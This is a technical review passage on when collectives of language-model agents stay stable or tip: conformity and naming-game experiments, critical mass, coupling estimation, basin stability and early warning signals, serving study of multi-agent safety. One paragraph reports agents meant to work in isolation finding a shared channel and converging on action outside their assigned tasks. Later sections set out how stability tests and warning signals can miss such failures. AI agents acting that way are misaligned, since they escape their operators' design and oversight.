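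Itkin first checked the limit in a simulation of ten agents in which large corrections level off. With delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting oscillations began at 1.017 times the predicted limit, the first strength tested above it. This shows that the linear limit is accurate for a mildly nonlinear equation, but the simulation contained no language model.

A language-model verifier's comments may not act like the term βx(t − δ). In September 2026 Itkin tested this with 400 factual questions and agents running a Qwen3.8 model. Three agents could revise their answers, four others kept giving fixed wrong answers, and the verifier responded either to the agents' current answers or to their answers from five rounds earlier. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated over the second half of the run.

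The agents often declined to answer, and these abstentions could not be scored as right or wrong. Itkin therefore calculated the widest range of effects that the missing scores would allow. The delay could have changed the standard deviation of the share by anything from −0.14 to +0.13 on questions from one dataset, TruthfulQA, and from −0.21 to +0.21 on questions from the other, PsiloQA. The study therefore does not establish whether the delay made the fluctuations larger or smaller. Itkin also did not measure β, so even a clear increase would not have confirmed the formula.

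Numeric questions gave a clearer result, but in a much more artificial setting. Itkin used a program to calculate a corrected estimate and instruct the agents to follow it, with β set to 0.5. This value is well below the limit of 2 without a delay, but well above the limit of 0.285 with a five-round delay. In five of six models, estimates fluctuated significantly more with the delay. For Qwen3.6-35B, the fluctuations were almost five times as large.

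An agent that copied the suggested number exactly would reproduce the equation, so the experiment mainly shows that most models pass on a correction calculated by a program. It covered only eight questions, and Itkin describes the comparison as exploratory. The original analysis plan excluded runs in which the estimates barely moved, which left two of the six models with no undelayed runs to compare. Itkin later found that the program had mislabelled the delays, and the values above are corrected.

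### When a majority becomes stable

Some of the best evidence for simple models comes from experiments with very simple choices. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), groups of agents chose between two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward, and no instruction to agree.

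Let m be the lead of the first option, from −1 when nobody chooses it to 1 when everybody does. For nine of the ten models shown, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

(1 + tanh(βm))/2.

Here β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The expected lead after all agents choose again is tanh(βm), the same function as in the earlier two-convention example, where β was 2. Its slope at an even split is β, so linearization predicts that this split becomes unstable when β exceeds 1.

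Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent picks the minority option with probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters among N agents falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so a value measured in a small group can be too high for a large one. Complete agreement therefore becomes very unlikely above a certain group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

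*Science Advances* published a version of this work in August 2026. In the ScienceAlert article *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo's own caution that the results do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

Real opinions usually mean something to a language model, which can lead it to prefer one side. To account for this, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias, h, to the majority's lead, m, and fitted the formula (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))/2 to nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. If conformity, β, is strong and the bias is weak, a majority that goes against the agents' own bias can sustain itself. That majority loses stability in a fold, where the slope of the update reaches one. For β = 2, the fold occurs at a bias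 of 0.27, where the agents' own preference influences them as much as a 27-point lead would.

The researchers fitted β and h to individual agents' choices, then calculated a boundary between opinion pairs for which a majority opposed to the agents' own bias should persist and pairs for which it should not. More than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B were on the side where such majorities should persist. To test the prediction, the researchers took 20 opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents opposed to their own bias. The boundary separated the pairs for which the majority lasted from those for which the agents returned to their bias. Among these experiments, this is the strongest support for a calculation of this kind, because it predicted the behavior of whole groups from individual choices. But the agents faced the same prompt in both steps, and every agent could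 see all the others.

The majorities could also tip in the strict sense. In one group of 50 Gemma agents, the majority changed while 35 agents with fixed opinions were present, and it did not change back after those 35 left. For a pair of opinions on the other side of the boundary, the group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined and left.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also predicts a critical level of conformity, which depends on the models' initial bias and on randomness in the debate. In its experiments, the transition was gradual, as one would expect in small groups, and mixing different kinds of agents made it more gradual.

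### Agreement without much influence

A group can agree even if its members barely affect one another. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid, showed each one the yes-or-no states of its four nearest neighbours, and asked it which state it would like to have. De Nobili used the answers to estimate a coupling J and a bias h for three small open-weight models at different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is.

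In all three, the bias was much stronger than the coupling. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, where its bias was about 2.8. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all answer no still answers yes 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini's coupling was close to zero at every temperature, yet its agents agreed at low temperatures because they all had the same bias.

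A linear test would correctly classify such a group as stable, since a disturbance in one agent hardly reaches the others. But the agents' agreement is poor evidence that their answer is right. De Nobili points out that agreement among many copies of one model may be no more informative than repeated answers from a single copy.

How much bias matters depends on the model and the question. Yang found that on debatable subjects, including remote work, groups of four recent models stayed within about 1.5 points of their initial average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved about 46 points away from it, while Gemini groups hardly moved. Yazici and colleagues found much stronger biases on debatable subjects, but they used an older model and inferred opinions from written messages, so the results are hard to compare.

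Chance can also produce agreement. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* studies choices between options that are about equally good. Agents adapt to one another's outputs, so a few random early choices can spread until all the agents agree. Someone who saw only the final consensus could mistake it for a reasoned decision.

### Conventions and critical mass

Many experiments on tipping use the naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose a word. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few interactions, and agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Their agents settled on shared conventions, and groups could favour one word even when individual agents had no preference.

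They also measured critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents (agents that always use the same alternative word) needed to overturn an established convention. The thresholds ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, according to Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate a threshold for seven of twelve models, and none of the seven fell within the human range of 21% to 25%.

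*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of a Jacobian. An agent that remembers five interactions in a two-word game can have 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would choose each word, then simulated agents that followed this table. This made very large groups practical to simulate, and the results closely matched those of agents that queried the model directly. In the limit of an infinite group, the joint state is the share of agents with each memory, and the Jacobian can be calculated at both possible consensus states.

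The eigenvalues explained why some groups never reached consensus. In large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", both consensus states were unstable, so the group stayed mixed. For "old" and "young", one consensus state was unstable and the other was almost exactly on the stability boundary. For many other combinations of model and words, both consensus states were stable, so the eigenvalues could not show which word a group would settle on. That depended on the basins of attraction.

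Group size affected the outcome too. For one word pair, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A calculation for infinite groups or a test on ten agents can therefore give the wrong answer for a group of a different size.

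These calculations also assume that any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues put agents with the same tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On some sparse networks, the agents reached consensus on one of the two word pairs on which Llama groups had failed to agree. They did so because they kept meeting the same neighbours, which correlated their memories. The infinite-group model leaves out this correlation, so an unstable eigenvalue in that model did not prove instability on a network.

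A committed minority permanently changes the rules of some agents rather than causing a small, brief disturbance, so the eigenvalues of the original group do not give the critical mass needed to replace a convention. This threshold also depends on which alternative the minority supports. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured it for every pair in several sets of conventions. In one group of DeepSeek agents, 3% committed agents were enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21% and 29%. Making a third option available could raise or lower a threshold, even if no committed agent supported it.

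An operator who has measured a convention's resistance to one alternative therefore doesn't know its resistance to the others. Resistance also depends on the network. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median threshold ranged from 3% to 35% depending on which agents were committed. For most models, thresholds were lower on networks than in groups where everyone could meet, so a test without a network can make a convention look more secure than it is.

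### Fixed weights and unplanned couplings

None of these studies describes agents whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, changed during the experiment. The agents adapted only to the text in their prompts. Some had no memory beyond the current message, and those in the large naming games followed a fixed table. The assumption of fixed agent rules therefore holds in these experiments mainly because they were designed that way, and they do not test the criteria for learners that retrain on one another's output. Wei and colleagues came closest to such a test by fine-tuning image generators in every round.

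The studies also don't guarantee that a deployed system will be stable, because their designers chose which agents could communicate with each other, and an operator may not fully control that. Flint and colleagues mention a case in which agents that should have worked in isolation discovered a shared channel, developed conventions within hours, and within days converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. A coupling matrix based on the intended design would have had zeros for every pair of agents, so it would have passed the spectral test as long as each agent was stable by itself.

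## How can the stability of a real collective be measured?

An operator who can't rely on a collective's intended design has to measure the couplings from the agents' behavior. Couplings describe how one agent would have acted if another had acted differently and nothing else had changed. Because they are causal, finding out which agents move together isn't enough to measure them. Mahrous and Di Pietro make this point about their reflexivity matrix, whose entries depend on how an agent would respond to models that the others never deployed.

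### Agents that react to the same news

Suppose 100 agents ignore one another. Each agent's state is the current value of some public news plus a private error with the same variance as the news, and 90% of the news carries over to the next round. All the true couplings are zero. But if an analyst regresses each agent's next state on everyone's current state, every estimated coupling is about 0.009, because each current state contains information about the news, and the news predicts everyone's next state. Together these small couplings give a spectral radius of 0.89, which reflects only how persistent the news is. If 99% of the news carried over, the estimate would be 0.98.

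*Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) describes both this problem of common shocks and the tendency of people to choose peers who already resemble them. It handles common shocks by allowing for a separate average level in each period. This works if the news affects everyone equally, but it also removes any deviation that the whole group shares, which is often the one most likely to grow. If each of 100 agents truly reacts to every agent's state with a coupling of 0.011, the spectral radius is 1.1, but the adjustment removes all evidence of it.

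### Passive records and deliberate perturbations

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, compared passive estimates of friends' influence, made from ordinary records, with the result of a large experiment on Facebook. For a small random share of pairs of users and web links, Facebook withheld the stories that would have shown the user a friend sharing that link. The simplest passive estimate overstated the friends' influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for similar past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and using more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

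Overstating every coupling in a collective by 320% would make a true spectral radius of 0.3 look like 1.26. With the fullest adjustment, it would look like 0.33 at most. Passive records can therefore be good enough, but Eckles and Bakshy caution against relying on them for rare or new behaviours. Newly deployed agents also have no long history to adjust for.

Results for neural networks are similarly mixed. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) uses simulated neurons with known wiring, and warns that inferred connections can change with the network's activity while the wiring stays the same. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) recovers connections more successfully, with correlations between true and estimated strengths of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. But even a perfect correlation would not show whether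 a network is stable, because if every estimate were twice the true value, the correlation would be 1 but the estimated spectral radius would be twice the true one.

The operator of a group of software agents can measure their couplings without bias from common shocks by adding a small random nudge to each agent's state in every round, then regressing the agents' next states on the nudges. Because the nudges are unrelated to the news or to who chose whom, those factors only add noise to the estimates. If the nudges are as large as the agents' ordinary fluctuations, measuring each coupling to within about 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 rounds. The operator can nudge all the agents at once, as long as there are far fewer agents than rounds.

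Even when nobody can change the agents' states directly, it may be possible to randomise who meets whom. In *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data*, Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) study Hong Kong high school students whose teachers assigned their seats. The students later chose their own study partners and were more likely to choose someone who sat nearby. Chan and colleagues use the seating plan to isolate the part of this choice that came from seating, and find that study partners raise each other's maths scores. The method assumes that seatmates who don't study together have no effect on each other.

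It also becomes less precise in dense networks. If each of 100 agents reacts to the average of the other 99, those averages are almost identical, so there is little variation from which to estimate a reaction. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) proves that a standard estimator is still accurate in large populations if the number of links per person grows more slowly than the square root of the population, but denser networks require more data.

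Small perturbations measure only the Jacobian near the current state. They can show that a coupling reaches 0.4, but not that it never exceeds 0.4, and a gain matrix requires that upper bound. Perturbing one neighbour at a time can also miss how an agent responds to a group, as it did for DeepSeek's agents. The Lucas critique applies too, because agents who learn about the experiment may change the couplings it is meant to measure.

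### When measurement error decides the verdict

Even when estimates are unbiased, random errors in the entries of a large matrix can inflate its spectral radius. Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada (2020) prove in *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* that if the entries of an n-by-n matrix are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, its spectral radius is close to s√n for large n. This has the same form as May's criterion, with measurement errors in place of couplings. With 100 agents and errors of standard deviation 0.1, the estimated matrix would have a spectral radius of about one even if the agents didn't affect one another.

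An error that all the entries share is worse, because it adds up instead of partly cancelling. Tao (2010) proves in *Outliers in the spectrum of iid matrices with bounded rank perturbations* that a bias b shared by every entry of an n × n matrix creates a single large eigenvalue near bn. This is how couplings of 0.009 added up to 0.89 in the news example.

| Agents | Random error per coupling that gives a spectral radius of 1 | Shared bias that gives a spectral radius of 1 |
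|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

Tao also proves that if the true matrix has only a few nonzero eigenvalues and isn't too large, any eigenvalue clearly above s√n appears in the estimate close to its true value, despite random errors. With 100 agents and errors of 0.05 in the matrix entries, s√n is 0.5, so a true eigenvalue of 0.8 would be visible, while one of 0.3 would be lost among the eigenvalues produced by the errors. But if each agent retains 80% of its own deviation from one step to the next, those eigenvalues spread out around 0.8 instead of zero. The estimated spectral radius is then about 1.3, which makes a stable collective look unstable.

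More data reduces the errors slowly. Tsiamis and Pappas (2019), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification*, prove that for a linear system observed in a single run of N rounds, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, even if the system is on the stability boundary. If 100 weakly coupled agents with similar noise are observed without intervention for T rounds, the error matrix has a spectral radius of roughly √(100/T). Reducing it to 0.1 therefore takes about 10,000 rounds, and the agents may well have changed their rules by then.

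### Sparsity, aggregation and confidence bounds

If each agent reacts to only a few others, the analyst has fewer couplings to estimate. The lasso, a form of regression, sets weak couplings to exactly zero. According to *Spectral radius of random matrices with independent entries* (2019), when errors differ in size, the spectral radius of the error matrix is close to the square root of the spectral radius of the matrix of error variances. If each of 100 agents reacts to five known others and each of those couplings has an error of 0.1, this suggests that the error matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.22, compared with about 1 if all the couplings had that error.

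*Regularized estimation in sparse high-dimensional time series models* (2013) proves that the lasso can recover sparse couplings from time series. However, the proof assumes that the process is stable, which is what the analyst wants to find out. The lasso can also make an unstable collective look stable if many weak couplings matter together. For example, it might set all 10,000 couplings of 0.011 to zero, lowering the estimated spectral radius from 1.1 to zero.

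Aggregation combines similar agents into groups. If 100 agents form five groups of 20, the analyst needs only 25 couplings between group averages, and errors of 0.1 in the original couplings again give an error matrix with a spectral radius of about 0.22. But the averages do not show disagreements within a group. If half of a group moves up while the other half moves down by the same amount, the disturbance can grow without changing any average.

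A confidence bound helps show whether the data are good enough to judge stability. Setting every coupling to the upper end of its confidence interval is usually far too cautious. With 100 agents and standard errors of 0.02, raising every entry by two standard errors can add 4 to the spectral radius. Tao's paper gives a tighter limit for independent errors. With n agents and a standard error of s, the errors together can stretch a deviation by a factor of only about 2s√n, which is 0.4 here. The collective is very probably stable if no unstable matrix lies within 0.4 of the estimate. A normal matrix meets this condition only if its estimated spectral radius is below 0.6. The requirement can be much stricter for non-normal matrices, since a change of 0.002 was enough to destabilise the earlier pair, whose spectral radius was 0.9.

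*Finite-sample-based Spectral Radius Estimation and Stabilizability Test for Networked Control Systems* (2021) derives an error bound for the spectral radius itself. Its method requires restarting the system from zero many times, which is easy with software agents but usually impossible with a market.

### Disturbing the collective and counting the returns

An analyst who can run copies or simulations of a collective can estimate its basin stability without measuring any couplings. The estimate is the fraction of random disturbances from which the collective recovers. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues proposed this method in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013).

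The standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true basin stability and N is the number of trials. It is largest when S is one half, so with 500 trials it is at most about 0.022. It doesn't depend on the number of agents, although larger collectives take longer to simulate. An analyst can find out which agents are the weak points by disturbing one at a time, as *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) describes for networks of oscillators.

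An absolute error of 0.022 is too large when failures are rare. If one disturbance in 1,000 tips the collective, there is a 61% chance that 500 trials will show no failures. Even with no failures in 500 trials, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a collective that experiences 1,000 such disturbances a year would tip about six times. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

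Random trials are even less informative about deliberate attacks. Suppose 100 agents tip if their joint state moves more than half a unit in one particular direction. A disturbance of one unit in a random direction has less than a one in ten million chance of moving the state that far in that direction. An opponent could choose that direction, so the analyst also has to search for the smallest harmful disturbance.

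The estimate can also fail for numerical reasons. Schultz and his coauthors tested a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries. Rounding errors changed where some runs ended but barely affected the percentages. In a second system, every point in one basin had points from other basins arbitrarily close to it, and the estimates changed by up to 50% depending on the precision of the calculation. They recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that it changes by less than the standard error.

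### Slow recovery as an early warning

The slowing recovery of a collective near a fold is known as critical slowing down. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have died out, so the variance rises. Each state also becomes more similar to the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation. For the earlier fold, dx/dt = x² − m, with small random noise:

| m | Recovery rate | Variance compared with m = 1 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
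|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

An analyst can look for these trends in ordinary records without knowing the couplings. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes these trends as common to many complex systems.

Early warning signals can work well in the laboratory. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studies a heated device that starts to produce loud, regular sound waves when its settings pass a Hopf bifurcation. The signals gave no false alarms when the settings stayed below that point. But the faster the settings changed, the less time there was between the warning and the transition.

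Honeybee colonies were a harder test. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored how well each signal separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48 in daily temperatures, and 0.53 and 0.38 in readings taken every 20 minutes. A fall in the mean temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66.

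Even this best signal gave poor warnings. At the alarm threshold that best separated the groups, it missed two of the five collapsing colonies in the daily data and raised false alarms in all five healthy ones. In the 20-minute data, it raised an alarm in all ten. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, and temperature is only a rough guide to a colony's strength. But Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that does slow down before it collapses, and found no lasting significant signal in a year of data. With much longer records, the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant, far too late to help a beekeeper.

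False alarms matter most when real transitions are rare. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance threshold that caught 90% of approaching transitions had a false alarm rate of 49%. If one collective in 20 is approaching a transition, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Studies of past collapses can hide this problem. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapse purely by chance can display the same statistical patterns beforehand as systems approaching a transition.

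In a collective, the analyst's choice of what to observe also matters. Suppose 100 agents have independent noise, and only a deviation they all share is slow to recover. When the growth factor for that deviation rises from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the group's average rises more than fivefold, but each agent's variance rises by just 4%. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) similarly finds that in systems with several dimensions, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point.

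Some kinds of tipping give no such warning. A single large shock or an opponent's deliberate push can move a collective out of its basin without any earlier loss of stability. Rate-induced tipping may not show these signals either, and a sudden change in the agents' rules or a shrinking basin like the one in the cubic example does not. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) adds that some systems slow down without then shifting abruptly.

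### Spectral signatures of institutions

A recent proposal would use spectral measures to monitor whether people are losing influence as AI systems join markets, social networks and political institutions. It treats each institution as a network whose members adjust their prices, opinions or preferences, x, towards those of their neighbours, according to dx/dt = −Lx. The matrix L, the graph Laplacian, is calculated from the link strengths. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the rate at which the most persistent disagreement dies out, and the corresponding eigenvector shows which members are on each side of that disagreement.

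The proposal would track how often AI systems lie on the paths that connect different institutions, how much faster AI systems reach agreement among themselves than people do, and whether the network's main division is between people and AI systems.

These quantities describe who is connected to whom, but they don't measure stability. In this model, if the links are positive and symmetric, every disagreement dies out regardless of their strength. A low λ₂ therefore means that agreement is slow, not that disagreement will grow.

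The speed of agreement also doesn't measure influence in this model. The average of the members' values never changes, so the group always settles at its initial average. If four people and four AI systems start with different prices, both sides have equal weight in the final price, even if the AI systems agree among themselves a hundred times faster. Faster agreement could matter if somebody decides before the whole group has settled, or if influence runs mostly one way, but measuring that would require a different model.

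The supporting evidence is thin, consisting mainly of worked examples and earlier research in which related methods identified political blocs in the US Congress and communities in other networks. This evidence supports using eigenvectors to find divisions, but it doesn't show that the proposed measures change before people lose influence. One worked example also gives the wrong λ₂ for two groups of four traders joined by two links of strength 0.1. It reports 0.19, but λ₂ can't exceed 0.1 in such a network.

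The proposal's supporters acknowledge that real influence often has to be inferred from correlations, and that the averaging model does not cover strategic behaviour or coalitions. Relying on correlations is a serious problem for AI systems in particular, because copies of one model that read the same news would appear closely connected even if they ignored one another.

### An order of checks

An analyst can test the five premises in the following order. Measurement comes first because the next two checks use the measured couplings.

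1. Accurately measured couplings: estimate the couplings from random nudges where possible. Compare the likely error, including any shared bias, with the distance to the nearest unstable matrix. If the error is larger, the data do not support a verdict.
2. Long horizon: calculate how much the matrix can amplify a disturbance over the number of rounds that matters, and whether that much growth is acceptable.
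3. Fixed couplings: repeat the measurement at different times and under different conditions, then bound the joint spectral radius of all the matrices found.
4. Fixed agent rules: add whatever the agents learn to the joint state. Measure again after they have had time to adapt, and once more after they know about the guarantee.
5. Small disturbance: estimate basin stability for plausible disturbances, including ones that hit many agents at once, then search for the smallest push that tips the collective.
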